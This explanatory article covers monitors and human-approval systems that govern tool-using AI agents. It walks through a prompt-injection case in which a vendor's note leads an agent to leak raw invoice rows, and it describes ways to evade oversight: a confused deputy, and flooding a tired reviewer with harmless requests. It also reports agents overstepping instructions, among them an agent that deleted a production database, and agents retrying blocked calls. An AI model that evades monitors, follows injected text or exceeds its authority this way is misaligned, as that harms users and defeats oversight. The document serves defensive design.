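# Human approval of agent actions flagged by history-dependent rules

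## Rules that depend on what an agent has already done

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop, for example to search an inbox, query a database, write a file or send a payment. The organisations that run agents set rules for them. Many of these rules concern one action taken alone, such as a ban on deleting records. Others, called history-dependent rules, depend on the agent's earlier steps, such as which data it has read, which checks it has skipped or how much it has spent. When an agent is about to break a history-dependent rule, the software around it can refuse the action or pause it until a person decides whether to allow it.

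Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, call pausing for human approval the most common safeguard for agents that act on a user's behalf. It suits dangers visible in the action itself. A prompt asking whether to send a file to a certain address lets a person catch a wrong address, but it doesn't show where the file's contents came from.

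### The loop and the monitor

At each turn of the loop, the model receives the task and the record of what has happened so far. It outputs either a proposed tool call or a statement that the task is finished. A tool is an ordinary function, and a tool call names the function and its arguments, such as send_money with a recipient and an amount. The surrounding program runs the call and adds the result to the record. The trajectory is the ordered record of calls and results in one task.

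The same agent can follow different trajectories on the same task because the model chooses each step based on earlier results. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) conclude that nobody can verify an agent's behaviour at design time, because there is no single behaviour to verify, and that it has to be checked while the agent runs.

A monitor outside the model records tool calls, keeps the facts the rules need and checks each proposed call before it runs. Because it is outside the model, it can stop a bad call even after the model has proposed it. An instruction in the prompt can only make the model less likely to propose one.

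A monitor also has to identify the agent's actions, which is difficult when a tool runs arbitrary shell commands, because a single call can contain dozens of actions. *Tether* (2026), a monitor for coding agents, traces the requests that programs make to the operating system and infers the agent's actions from them. For trajectories whose actions it can model, it caught every violation on two coding benchmarks, with a false-positive rate of 2.3 to 5.0 per cent.

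### Why some rules need a memory

*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives two example rules. The first denies any transfer above 10 credits, and the monitor can apply it by reading the amount in the current call. The second denies a transfer if it would bring the team's spending over the past 24 hours above the team's limit. If that limit is 10 credits, the monitor allows a transfer of 2 credits when the team has spent 8 but denies an identical call when it has spent 9.

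Common policy engines come from access control, where the current request usually contains everything needed for a decision. Cedar, a widely used policy language, is stateless by design, so it doesn't remember earlier requests. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) identifies this as a limit for agent workflows that depend on the order of actions. The application can work around it by computing the historical fact itself and passing it in with the request. *OpenKedge* (2026), a prototype built on Cedar, does this for a rule that forbids an agent from updating a record if a human operator changed it within the past hour and the agent's trust score is below 0.8. Something outside the engine still has to keep an accurate history, which is hard when several agents spend from one budget at once.

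Extensions with built-in memory are also appearing. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) cites Amazon's documentation of "temporal policies" for its Bedrock AgentCore service. It also cites Dogwood, a reference interpreter that adds conditions on past events to policies derived from Cedar and is not meant for production.

Kaptein and colleagues write the general case as a function, π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1], which gives the probability that an agent's proposed step breaks the rule. A is the agent's identity, P the path it has taken so far, s* the proposed step, and Σ a set of facts shared across all the organisation's agents. Ordinary access control is the special case that uses only A and the type of s*. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. They say that for most rules the monitor can avoid the slow work of checking a long history at every step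 by keeping a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity of any data read so far, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps taken.

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, reach the same conclusion from a single task. A user asks an agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week". A plain list of allowed tools must include the tools for listing transactions and sending money, which permits any payment to anyone. A rule can't fix the recipient and amount in advance, because the agent learns them only by reading the transactions. A rule that tracks earlier calls can require the agent to list the transactions first, and then pay only a sender and an amount that appeared there. In Sapien, a policy engine built at Google, such rules are patterns over sequences of calls, which the engine compiles into a state machine that follows the agent's progress.

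On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks across 32 applications, Sapien's policies ruled out 64.6 per cent of 212 attacks, against 32.4 per cent for lists of allowed tools, on the assumption that the attacker already controlled the agent completely. Part of that gap comes from limits on arguments, which need no history, so the comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of remembering earlier steps. Hossain and colleagues tested this benefit more directly by taking a working monitor and removing only the state it carries from one step to the next. Its detection of violations that depend on earlier steps fell from 69 of 80 to 16 of 80.

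### Three families of rules

Data-flow rules restrict where information may go. A typical one forbids an agent from sending raw customer data outside the company. Reading the customer database is harmless by itself, and so is emailing an outsider, but an agent that does the first and then the second may be leaking data. Inspecting either step alone will not reveal the leak.

Order rules require one step to come before another, as when a team forbids deployment until the tests have passed. *ActPlane* (2026), a system for enforcing policies on coding agents, includes a rule that allows a commit only if the tests have passed since the most recent edit, because an earlier pass doesn't cover the new code. Some prerequisites also expire. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests a rule that lets an agent execute an operation only if somebody authorised it less than eight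 hours ago. On the agent logs the paper examined, however, its generic rules amounted to detecting a type of action, and timing mattered only in a short trace written for the purpose.

Models sometimes break rules about the order of actions when nothing enforces them. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on simulated retail and airline customer service, where policy requires the agent to confirm a customer's identity before doing anything else. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policies 77.4 per cent of the time and GPT-5 83.7 per cent. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. In one case, a customer asked to return a camera, and the agent fetched and disclosed her order details without checking who she was, even though a second language model was screening its output against the policy.

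Cumulative rules cap a running total, such as money spent, messages sent or records exported. Peng and Wu's 24-hour budget is one such rule. In an experiment in *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), an engine without memory approved all 500 financial transfer requests in a series, each valid by itself. With memory added, the same scoring function approved 2. The experimenters built the series to produce that contrast, so the result shows that an engine without memory can miss such a pattern, but it is little evidence of how often real agents produce one. A cumulative rule must also define what counts toward the total. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) counts a send against the quota before the tool runs, so a failed send still uses up the agent's one permitted attempt. Otherwise an agent could keep retrying a message that had in fact gone out.

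### The invoice example

Hossain and colleagues give a small example. An agent must reconcile supplier invoices and report the result to an outside auditor, and its user has told it to send only summary totals. Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has hidden instructions, a technique called prompt injection. The agent follows them and copies raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv, then asks to send the file to the auditor.

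Each step passes when the monitor checks it alone. The agent has to read the invoices to total them, and writing a working file is routine. The final call uses an email tool the user has permitted, goes to an auditor the user has approved as recipient, and attaches a file with an unremarkable name. The sequence still breaks a data-flow rule because of how the attachment relates to the rows that went into it and the restriction the user stated at the start. Hossain and colleagues call this a "cumulative" failure, their term for any violation that appears only in relation to earlier events.

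A machine with two states is enough to catch it. In CLEAN, report.csv contains no raw rows. In RAW, it does.

```
CLEAN -- any call that puts no raw rows in report.csv --> CLEAN
CLEAN -- copy raw rows into report.csv ----------------> RAW
RAW   -- replace the contents with totals only --------> CLEAN
RAW   -- any call that neither replaces nor sends it --> RAW
RAW   -- send report.csv to the auditor ---------------> no transition
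```

The monitor starts in CLEAN and follows one arrow per call. Reading the invoices and the vendor's note leaves it in CLEAN. Copying the rows moves it to RAW, which has no arrow for the send, so the monitor stops that call. If the agent had written only totals, the monitor would still have been in CLEAN and would have allowed the same send.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) introduced this construction, called "security automata", to describe exactly which policies a system can enforce by watching a program run and halting it before a violation. The paper's first example also has two states and forbids sending any message after reading a file. Applied literally to the invoices, that rule would also block the honest summary, so the states above track the contents of the file rather than the act of reading it.

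### Labels

Monitors attach a label to each piece of data and the same label to anything the agent derives from it. A monitor that tracked only the original file would be easy to evade, because the agent could copy report.csv to final.csv, compress it, or paste its contents into an email.

In Agenra a label has three parts: a sensitivity level on a scale from Public to TopSecret, a set of categories such as "credentials", and a flag for whether the data came from a trusted source. When an operation combines two inputs, the monitor computes the label of the result as

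(s₁, C₁, t₁) ⊔ (s₂, C₂, t₂) = (max(s₁, s₂), C₁ ∪ C₂, t₁ ∧ t₂).

When an agent combines two inputs, the result takes the higher of their sensitivity levels and all of their categories, and it is trusted only if both inputs were. For example, if the raw invoice rows are Confidential and trusted and the vendor's note is Internal and untrusted, a file built from both is Confidential and untrusted.

With labels, the invoice rule fits on one line: only Public data may go to the auditor. It now covers every copy under every name. But the totals derive from the raw rows and would inherit their Confidential label, so the rule would block the message the user asked for. Agenra resolves this by letting the application declare certain operations trustworthy. In its example, an operation called Sanitize selects the approved fields of a private report. The output becomes Public while the original stays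 Confidential, so the agent may email the summary but not the report. This protects the private data only if Sanitize works as declared, because changing a label removes nothing from the data.

Inheritance is a cautious rule. Hossain and colleagues give a new file the ancestry of every input the agent read while writing it, whether or not the input affected the file's content. Working out that ancestry is called provenance tracing, where provenance is the record of the sources and steps that produced a piece of data. Some caution is unavoidable. Schneider points out that whether information flows between two places depends on what would have happened in other possible runs, and a monitor can observe only the current run. Monitors that aim to prevent leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule, which can block harmless calls.

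### Allow, deny or escalate

Schneider's monitors could only terminate the program. *More Enforceable Security Policies* analysed monitors that can also suppress a single action, or insert others, and let the program continue. Agent monitors usually either allow a call, deny it, or escalate it, which means pausing the call and asking a person to decide. OpenKedge adds escalation to Cedar's two verdicts for rules that their authors have marked for human review. Peng and Wu treat escalation as an intermediate outcome because the call must still be allowed or denied after the person has answered and the monitor has dealt with anything that changed in the meantime.

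Tiffany and colleagues argue against escalating blocked calls to the user, because asking about every one shifts the burden of enforcement onto the human. Sapien instead returns the denial to the agent with the reason, and the agent tries another way. On Toolathlon, agents resolved 84 per cent of blocked calls within one retry. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of shorter tasks, only 17 of 54 denials were followed by an allowed call, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a denial failed. Most of those denials blocked the action the task was meant to perform, such as changing a scheduled payment, and the agent had no other way to get the same result.

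Some of Sapien's denials were also plainly wrong, including two that a person would have cleared up in seconds. One policy required a booking at "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". Another rejected a change to a rent "standing order" because the bank's records stored the order as a one-time payment.

Better rules would fix mistakes like these, but they would not help when a generally forbidden sequence is right in a particular case. Suppose the auditor has found a discrepancy and the user has agreed by telephone to hand over the underlying rows. The agent copies the rows into report.csv and asks to send it, and the trajectory matches the attack call for call, apart from the vendor's note. If there were no note and the agent had copied the rows by mistake, its trajectory would be identical to the authorized one. No rule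 that takes only the trajectory as input can distinguish these two cases, because the user knows about the telephone call but the trajectory does not include it.

Kaptein and colleagues accept that a human reviewer can exercise judgment that no policy function can replicate, but they treat approval as an action that a governance mechanism can invoke, not as a mechanism in its own right. In their account, most of the work is deciding when to ask for approval, what to show the reviewer and what the answer permits afterwards. A reviewer who has to read a lot of context under time pressure may approve actions without properly assessing them.

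## Deciding which violations reach a person, and which person

Asking a person about a rule violation is useful only if that person has the right to permit the flagged action and might have a good reason to. A bank's customer has no right to waive the bank's identity check, so a monitor that let the customer approve skipping it would defeat the check. Other violations don't need to reach a person, because the agent can carry out the step it missed and try again.

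### From a proposed call to a verdict

A monitor can reach its verdict by going down a short list and stopping at the first line that fits:

```
the evidence is incomplete               --> obtain it, or deny
the call breaks no rule                  --> allow
the agent can comply in another way      --> deny and give the reason
nobody within reach may waive the rule   --> deny
someone within reach may waive the rule  --> escalate to that person
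```

A rule might allow a commit only if the tests have passed since the last edit. If the agent edited a file after its last test run, the commit would break the rule, and the agent can comply by running the tests again. If the agent did run the tests but the monitor lost the result, nobody knows whether the commit would break the rule. An approver could only guess, but the agent can run the tests again to find out whether they pass.

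Sometimes a person knows the fact that the monitor lacks. When a spreadsheet has no label, its owner can say whether it contains customer data, and the monitor can then apply the rule as written. The request to the owner is for information, not permission. If the monitor presents it as an ordinary approval request, the approver may assume that the monitor has already checked the contents.

If the evidence is still missing, the safe verdict is to deny the action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lets an action proceed only after every applicable control has confirmed it. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives companies similar advice in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which recommends denying an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable, or when the agent attempts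 something new for which the organisation has no approval policy.

The third line of the list avoids the most questions, but a monitor often can't determine in advance whether the agent has another way to comply. It can deny the first attempt with a reason and escalate if the agent makes the same call again. Escalation is most useful when the rule blocks the action the user asked for, as most of Sapien's denials on AgentDojo did.

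Tallam lists further responses that can make it unnecessary to ask a person. The system can modify the call's arguments, for instance by removing the raw rows from an attachment. It can also restrict what the agent may do from then on, defer the call until some condition holds, or roll back an action that has already taken effect.

IMDA names four kinds of action that should wait for a person:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in a medical or legal matter
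- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending a message or making a payment
- atypical behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- anything above a limit that the user has set, such as a purchase over a certain amount

Most of these criteria concern the action itself. Only atypical behaviour clearly requires a record of what came before, because the monitor has to know what is normal. The list is also so broad that, read literally, it would require approval for every message sent by an agent whose job is to answer email. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale.

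In July 2026, Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a proposal for financial agents. According to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*, SAFR checks each proposed action against the agent's permissions and risk limits and assigns it one of four outcomes. These include running automatically, pausing, and running with a flag for review. Running with a flag suits actions the bank can undo, because the agent doesn't have to wait, but the review would come too late for a payment the bank can't recover. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) cautions that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

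### Who may waive a rule

In the invoice example, the user set the summary-only limit and can lift it to share the raw rows with the auditor. Suppose the rows include suppliers' bank details, which the finance department forbids anyone to send outside the company. The user's agreement with the auditor doesn't override that rule, so the monitor has to request approval from whoever in finance is responsible for the data. If the file also contains a password, a security rule applies as well. If the security team has decided that nobody can grant an exception to that rule while a task is running, the monitor should deny the call without requesting approval.

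Tallam's account of delegation explains why the user's approval shouldn't settle all three. An agent receives its authority through a chain, for example from an employee to a planning agent, then to a second agent that runs the tools. Each link may pass on less authority than it holds but never more, so the last agent can do only what every link could permit. An approval is another grant of authority by the user, so the same limit should apply to it.

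A user who may approve any flagged call could reach forbidden data through the agent. For example, if the agent's account can read payroll records that the user can't, the user can have the agent fetch them. Security researchers call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program with wide authority misuses it on behalf of someone with less. An attacker could exploit the same gap by planting instructions that lead the agent to send a plausible approval request to a user who doesn't know the finance department's rule.

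IMDA suggests letting users add their own restrictions to the organisation's, since people differ in how much risk they accept. A user could then require approval for every purchase over 50 dollars when the company's limit is 500, but could not raise that limit to 5,000.

The monitor needs a record of who owns each rule so that it can send requests to the right person. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Microsoft in which every tool has a policy written by its developer or by the organisation's security team. When an agent uses several tools, the system combines their policies, keeps the strictest limit on each point and records which policy imposed it. The record is meant for audits, but the monitor could also use it to determine whom to ask. If one call breaks rules with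 different owners, each owner has to approve it.

An approver also has to understand the action. IMDA gives the example of people who write software by describing it to an agent and may lack the engineering skill to review the code. They may have the right to approve a change to their own project but be unable to judge it.

### Why history-dependent rules multiply requests

A history-dependent rule can flag every action that follows an event, whereas a rule about a single action flags only that action. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studies a common history-dependent rule, which permits a consequential call only if the agent decided on it in a trusted context. The context is everything the model has read so far in the task. Once the agent reads an untrusted email, the whole context becomes untrusted, and so does every decision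 the model makes afterwards.

Suppose a harmless email lists ten tasks, each of which needs one consequential call. After the agent reads the email, the monitor flags all ten calls. The invoice agent has the same problem because the vendor's note comes from outside the company. After reading it, the agent can't email even the correct totals without triggering an approval request.

Secrecy rules accumulate in a similar way. In the Microsoft system, the sensitivity of a session rises to that of the most sensitive data the agent has touched and never falls. Schneider and colleagues checked which of 16 tool policies could operate together in one session. In the default setting, which requires every tool to have clearance for the session's most sensitive data, the system rejected 79.2 per cent of pairs and 95.5 per cent of triples. A looser setting, which lets tools without that clearance handle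 the data as long as nothing sensitive leaves the organisation, still rejected 42.5 per cent of pairs and 60.5 per cent of triples. These are shares of all possible combinations, and real agents don't pick tools at random, but the figures indicate how quickly conflicts build up as an agent uses more tools. If each rejection became an approval request, most sessions with several tools would involve a person.

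### Approval load and TCR@k

Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures of how much an agent depends on its approver. Let v(τ) be the number of calls in a trajectory τ that the monitor can't show to comply with the rules. For a set of n tasks,

load = the sum of v(τ) over all completed tasks

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(τ) ≤ k) / n

One measure is the approval load, or "HITL load" (for "human in the loop"). Another is the task completion rate with at most k approval requests per task, or TCR@k. TCR@0 includes only the tasks that the agent finishes without asking anyone, and TCR@∞ includes every task it finishes, however often it asks.

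For example, an agent might attempt four tasks, completing three with 0, 1 and 4 requests and failing the fourth after 6. Its load is 5, because requests from the failed task don't count. Its TCR@0 is 25 per cent, TCR@1 is 50 per cent and TCR@4 is 75 per cent.

Kolluri and colleagues measured four agents on AgentDojo's banking, messaging, travel and office tasks and averaged the results over five runs. One agent asked a person to approve every consequential call. Another was identical except that a monitor tracked labels and requested approval only for calls it couldn't clear. A third used FIDES, an earlier system that hides untrusted text from the model. FIDES puts each untrusted result into a named variable, which the agent can pass to a tool without reading it. A separate, isolated model can answer questions about the contents. The agent can also open the variable, but the agent's context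 then becomes untrusted.

The fourth agent, Prudentia, adds planning to FIDES. Its instructions state the rules for each tool, and it tracks the label on its own context. Before opening a variable, it must explain why it needs the contents and which calls it expects to make next. It can also ask the user to endorse the data, so one request replaces the ten in the to-do example.

| Agent | Load, o3-mini | TCR@0, o3-mini | TCR@∞, o3-mini | Load, GPT-5 | TCR@0, GPT-5 | TCR@∞, GPT-5 |
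|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% | 62.5% | 52.0 | 35.1% | 72.3% |
| Basic label tracking | 32.4 | 35.5% | 62.5% | 40.4 | 43.4% | 72.3% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% | 64.3% | 41.3 | 57.1% | 78.9% |
| Prudentia | 16.4 | 59.1% | 69.8% | 7.3 | 72.7% | 80.0% |

With o3-mini, label tracking alone removed a third of the requests, and the agent completed the same number of tasks. FIDES removed many more, and Prudentia raised the share of tasks finished without any request from the original 24.3 per cent to 59.1 per cent. The gain from FIDES depends on the model, however. With GPT-5, its load was no lower than that of label tracking alone, while Prudentia's fell to 7.3. Prudentia with GPT-5 completed 79.5 per cent of tasks when allowed one request per task, almost as many as with unlimited requests.

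An agent can also lower its load by failing, since failed tasks don't count, so the load means little without the completion rate. With the older GPT-4o, FIDES had the lowest load of the four agents, at 7.8, but completed only 56.3 per cent of tasks, against 72.2 per cent for the agent that asked about everything. In most of its failed tasks, FIDES kept repeating calls that the rules forbade, so the load understates how many requests a real approver would see.

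Prudentia lowers the load on people but uses more computation. On the banking tasks with o3-mini, it processed about 17,400 input tokens per task, against about 500 for basic label tracking, and took 4.9 turns instead of 2.0. Kolluri and colleagues priced only the GPT-4o runs, where the average cost of a task rose from 0.4–1.1 US cents to 3.9–6.3 cents, depending on the type of task. A person's time usually costs more than that. In a Business Times opinion piece, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, and tokens 20 to 25 per cent.

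Planning helps most when the agent never needs to read the untrusted text. On WASP, a benchmark in which a browsing agent posts comments or upvotes on simulated websites, Prudentia needed no approvals, while the agent that asked about everything averaged 1.0 to 3.7 requests per task. When a task depends on the contents of an untrusted email, a person still has to approve the calls or endorse the data.

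Kolluri and colleagues tested only security rules meant to stop prompt injection. A call that satisfies these rules can still be a mistake, for example if the model has misread the user's instructions, so their results don't justify removing approvals meant to catch such mistakes. The labels are also uncommon. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems in April 2026 for *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that 15 used approval during the task and none used trust labels on data.

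### Why most requests are false alarms

The AgentDojo runs contained no attacks, so every request was for a call that the approver could safely accept. Ordinary use is similar because violations are rare, so even an accurate monitor sends mostly false alarms.

Take a monitor that catches 89.2 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 5 of every 120 harmless actions. It checks 1,000 actions, of which one is a violation:

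999 × 5/120 ≈ 41.6 false alarms

1 × 0.892 ≈ 0.9 violations caught

Together they produce about 42 requests, and roughly 1 in 48 involves a real violation. An approver who accepted every request without reading it would be right about 47 times out of 48.

Catching more violations barely changes this ratio. If the monitor caught every one, about 1 request in 43 would involve a real violation. Cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise the ratio to about 1 in 6. The ratio would also be about 1 in 6 if ten of the 1,000 actions were violations instead of one. A designer who wants approvers to take requests seriously should therefore reduce false alarms first, provided that doing so doesn't make the monitor miss more violations.

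False alarms tend to cluster under history-dependent rules, because one untrusted email can taint the rest of a task. Some users would see no requests for days and then ten in a few minutes. The calculation instead assumes that false alarms are spread evenly across actions. It also leaves out actions that break a rule but that the rule's owner would rightly permit, such as the one agreed with the auditor by telephone.

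### Sandboxes and approved plans

A sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent can do little harm, removes the need for many approval requests. An agent without network access can't send the invoice rows to anyone, so its edits to report.csv don't need approval. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's article about its coding agent, says that someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and that any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. The invoice agent eventually has to send an email, and that call still needs a verdict.

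Sandboxes also tend to become more permissive. Wang and colleagues observe that users widen an agent's permissions whenever these get in the way, and that production systems have no principled way to narrow them again. They cite the July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a production database, and trace it to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to production systems during a development task.

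Approving a whole plan replaces many requests with one. For complex work, IMDA suggests letting a person edit the plan before the agent starts, not just accept or reject it. Terminal 3, a company in one of IMDA's case studies, does something similar for payroll. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources issues a digital credential that sets which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware then blocks and logs any action outside those limits.

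Payroll suits this method because its steps and amounts are largely known beforehand. Many tasks are less predictable. In the refund task from the Sapien paper, a plan approved before the agent had read the transactions would either leave the recipient unspecified or risk naming the wrong one. As Kolluri and colleagues note, an agent also cannot know a result's label until it receives the result, so an approved plan can still lead to a violation partway through. The agent must then stop and ask again, unless the plan was loose enough to permit almost anything.

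### An automated reviewer before the person

Another language model can judge flagged calls before they reach a person, as in Claude Code's auto mode. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's own site, Vorwerck (2026) reports that auto mode has become the default and that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

Most actions in Claude Code never reach the classifier, the model that reviews actions. Claude Code allows read-only tools, such as file search, without review. It also allows edits inside the project directory, because the user can inspect and reverse them through version control. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier, which checks it against more than twenty rules. These forbid mass deletion, sending internal data outside, disabling logs and pushing code without review,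 among other things. The classifier then decides whether the user authorised the action. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete branches on the shared server.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reasons through the case before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

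| | Harmless calls blocked | Real overreach missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

On 1,000 actions with one violation, the fast check would raise about 85 false alarms and the full process about 4. But the full process also misses more real overreach, about one case in six. That figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, sometimes because the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic concludes that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

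When Claude Code blocks a call, it first returns the denial to the agent rather than the user, with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. A false alarm therefore usually leads to just one retry. After three denials in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code stops the agent and prompts the user, or ends the process if there is no user interface. This limit protects against an agent that keeps trying variations until one passes.

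The classifier can't replace a monitor that tracks data. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the agent's own explanations. Anthropic withholds these so that injected instructions and persuasive excuses can't sway the verdict. So when the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that identifier in a query or made it up. In the invoice case, it could compare the user's instruction with the commands that built report.csv, but it couldn't check what the file contained. A label monitor can track the data that the classifier doesn't see, but labels don't express whether a call fits the user's request, which the classifier can judge.

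Companies that use auto mode also keep some decisions away from the classifier. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, use their settings to deny the most dangerous commands outright, including recursive deletes. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto goes back to checking each call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. At Garner Health, an engineering manager configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. The vendor chose these accounts from satisfied customers, and they don't show how well the arrangement works elsewhere. They do match the procedure above, which denies an action outright if nobody should waive the rule against it in the middle of a task, and asks a person only about calls where their judgment matters.

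Before auto mode existed, Nuro had built a reviewer in which a small model approved the routine 90 per cent of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person on Slack. Every false alarm in that design takes up someone's time, but a legitimate call that looks dangerous gets a human answer at once. Auto mode spares the user most false alarms, but the agent must find an alternative to a blocked action, and there may not be one.

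### How many requests a reviewer can handle

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens when a reviewer's attention runs out. The guard in this model gives each action a risk score, allows those below a threshold and escalates the rest. The reviewer's reliability after ℓ requests is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer judges the first 25 requests perfectly, catches a dangerous action with probability 0.6 at the 45th, and stays at 0.2 from the 65th onwards.

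Turan ran the model on 125 coding actions that a language model had scored for risk. With C = 25, escalating every action let 57 per cent of the dangerous ones through because the reviewer tired, while escalating 64 per cent of the actions let 42 per cent of the dangerous ones through. With C = 50, the best escalation rate was 72 per cent, which let 22 per cent of the dangerous actions through, compared with 39 per cent when the guard escalated everything.

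This is a simulation, and Turan chose the fatigue curve and says that the result follows from it. The formula has no term for rest, so the simulated reviewer never recovers. The best escalation rates are also no guide for ordinary work, because Turan filled the set with hard cases and labelled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or a block. Where one action in a thousand is dangerous, escalating 64 per cent of all actions would exhaust any reviewer. The model does show that if reviewers tire in roughly this way, an extra request about a harmless action can make a later dangerous one more likely to pass.

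An attacker could exploit that effect by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a guard that escalated 88 per cent of routine actions sent the reviewer about 44 requests for 50 harmless actions, and the malicious action got past the reviewer 40 per cent of the time. A guard that escalated 26 per cent stopped the attack until the attacker added about 100 harmless actions, but with about 250 harmless actions it did no better than the stricter guard.

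Turan's guard can only allow an action or escalate it, so each time it skips a question to the reviewer, a dangerous action may run unchecked. A monitor that can also deny actions avoids part of that trade-off because it can return a flagged call to the agent without asking the reviewer, although a wrong denial may prevent the agent from finishing the user's task.

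## Tracing the earlier steps and the data behind a request

When a monitor escalates a call, the approver needs to know which earlier steps make it a violation. A long trajectory can contain hundreds of steps, of which perhaps three matter. The monitor can find them by tracing the pending call's data back through a record of its sources. Hossain and colleagues built a system that does this, the Cumulative Consent Ledger (CCL).

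### The recorder and the graph

CCL's recorder logs the agent's calls as events. Each event holds the operation, its arguments, the resources involved, the observed effects and references to the data's origins. The recorder ignores the agent's own account of its work, because an agent that has followed injected instructions might falsely describe report.csv as a file of totals.

CCL builds a graph from these events with three kinds of link: "derived from", "copied to" and "granted access to". The first two track data from one file to the next. Access links matter because an agent can disclose a file without sending it. Suppose the agent shares a folder with the auditor and, twenty steps later, asks to save report.csv there. Saving the file would give the auditor the raw rows, even though no recipient appears in the call.

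Write L(z) for the ancestry of a file z, meaning the set of sources it may contain data from. When the agent writes a new file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, CCL applies the rule

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ).

The new file's ancestry includes at least everything in the ancestries of its inputs. The tracker may add ancestors, but it never drops one.

### Walking back from the send

A simplified log of the invoice task looks like this:

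```
E01   read the invoices
E02   read the vendor's note
E03   select the raw invoice rows
E04   write the selected rows to report.csv
next  send report.csv to the auditor
```

Let R stand for the raw rows and N for the vendor's note. Both are original sources, so L(R) = {R} and L(N) = {N}. The agent had read both when it wrote the file, so

L(report.csv) ⊇ {R} ∪ {N} = {R, N}.

To explain the pending send, the monitor follows the links backwards from the attachment, report.csv. E04 wrote that file using rows that E03 took from the invoices. The agent may have updated a calendar and written a dozen other files in the meantime, but the monitor never reaches those steps because no link leads from them to report.csv. The amount of work depends on how many ancestors the file has, not on the length of the trajectory.

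Even a file that contains only totals has R as an ancestor, so the ancestry set alone can't determine the verdict. Hossain and colleagues therefore check the restriction "summary totals only" against how the file was derived. The graph has to record the operation behind each link, because a sum satisfies the restriction and a copy doesn't.

Each argument of a call needs to be traced to its source separately, because the same source can be harmless in one argument and dangerous in another. The auditor's address came from the user's instruction, which is a good source for a recipient. If it had come from the vendor's note, the approver would have a second reason to refuse. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance methods for agents, gives the example of a web page that is safe to summarise but unsafe if an instruction hidden in it determines the recipient of an email.

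### Allowed, violating or unknown

Before the call runs, CCL projects its effect, in this case that a file built from raw invoice rows would reach the auditor. It compares that effect with the user's policy and returns one of three verdicts:

```
unknown    if the graph is incomplete for this call
violation  if the projected effect breaks the policy
allowed    otherwise
```

The monitor keeps the identifiers of the events and the policy clauses that its verdict depends on. A monitor that keeps only the highest sensitivity level read so far can stop a call, but it can't show the approver which file raised the level unless it also stores the corresponding event.

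The verdict is unknown when, for example, a script that the recorder couldn't observe wrote report.csv, so the record has no link from the file to its inputs. A monitor with only two verdicts would have to treat the file as clean or as a detected leak, and both would mislead the approver. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing, although the version they tested blocked those cases.

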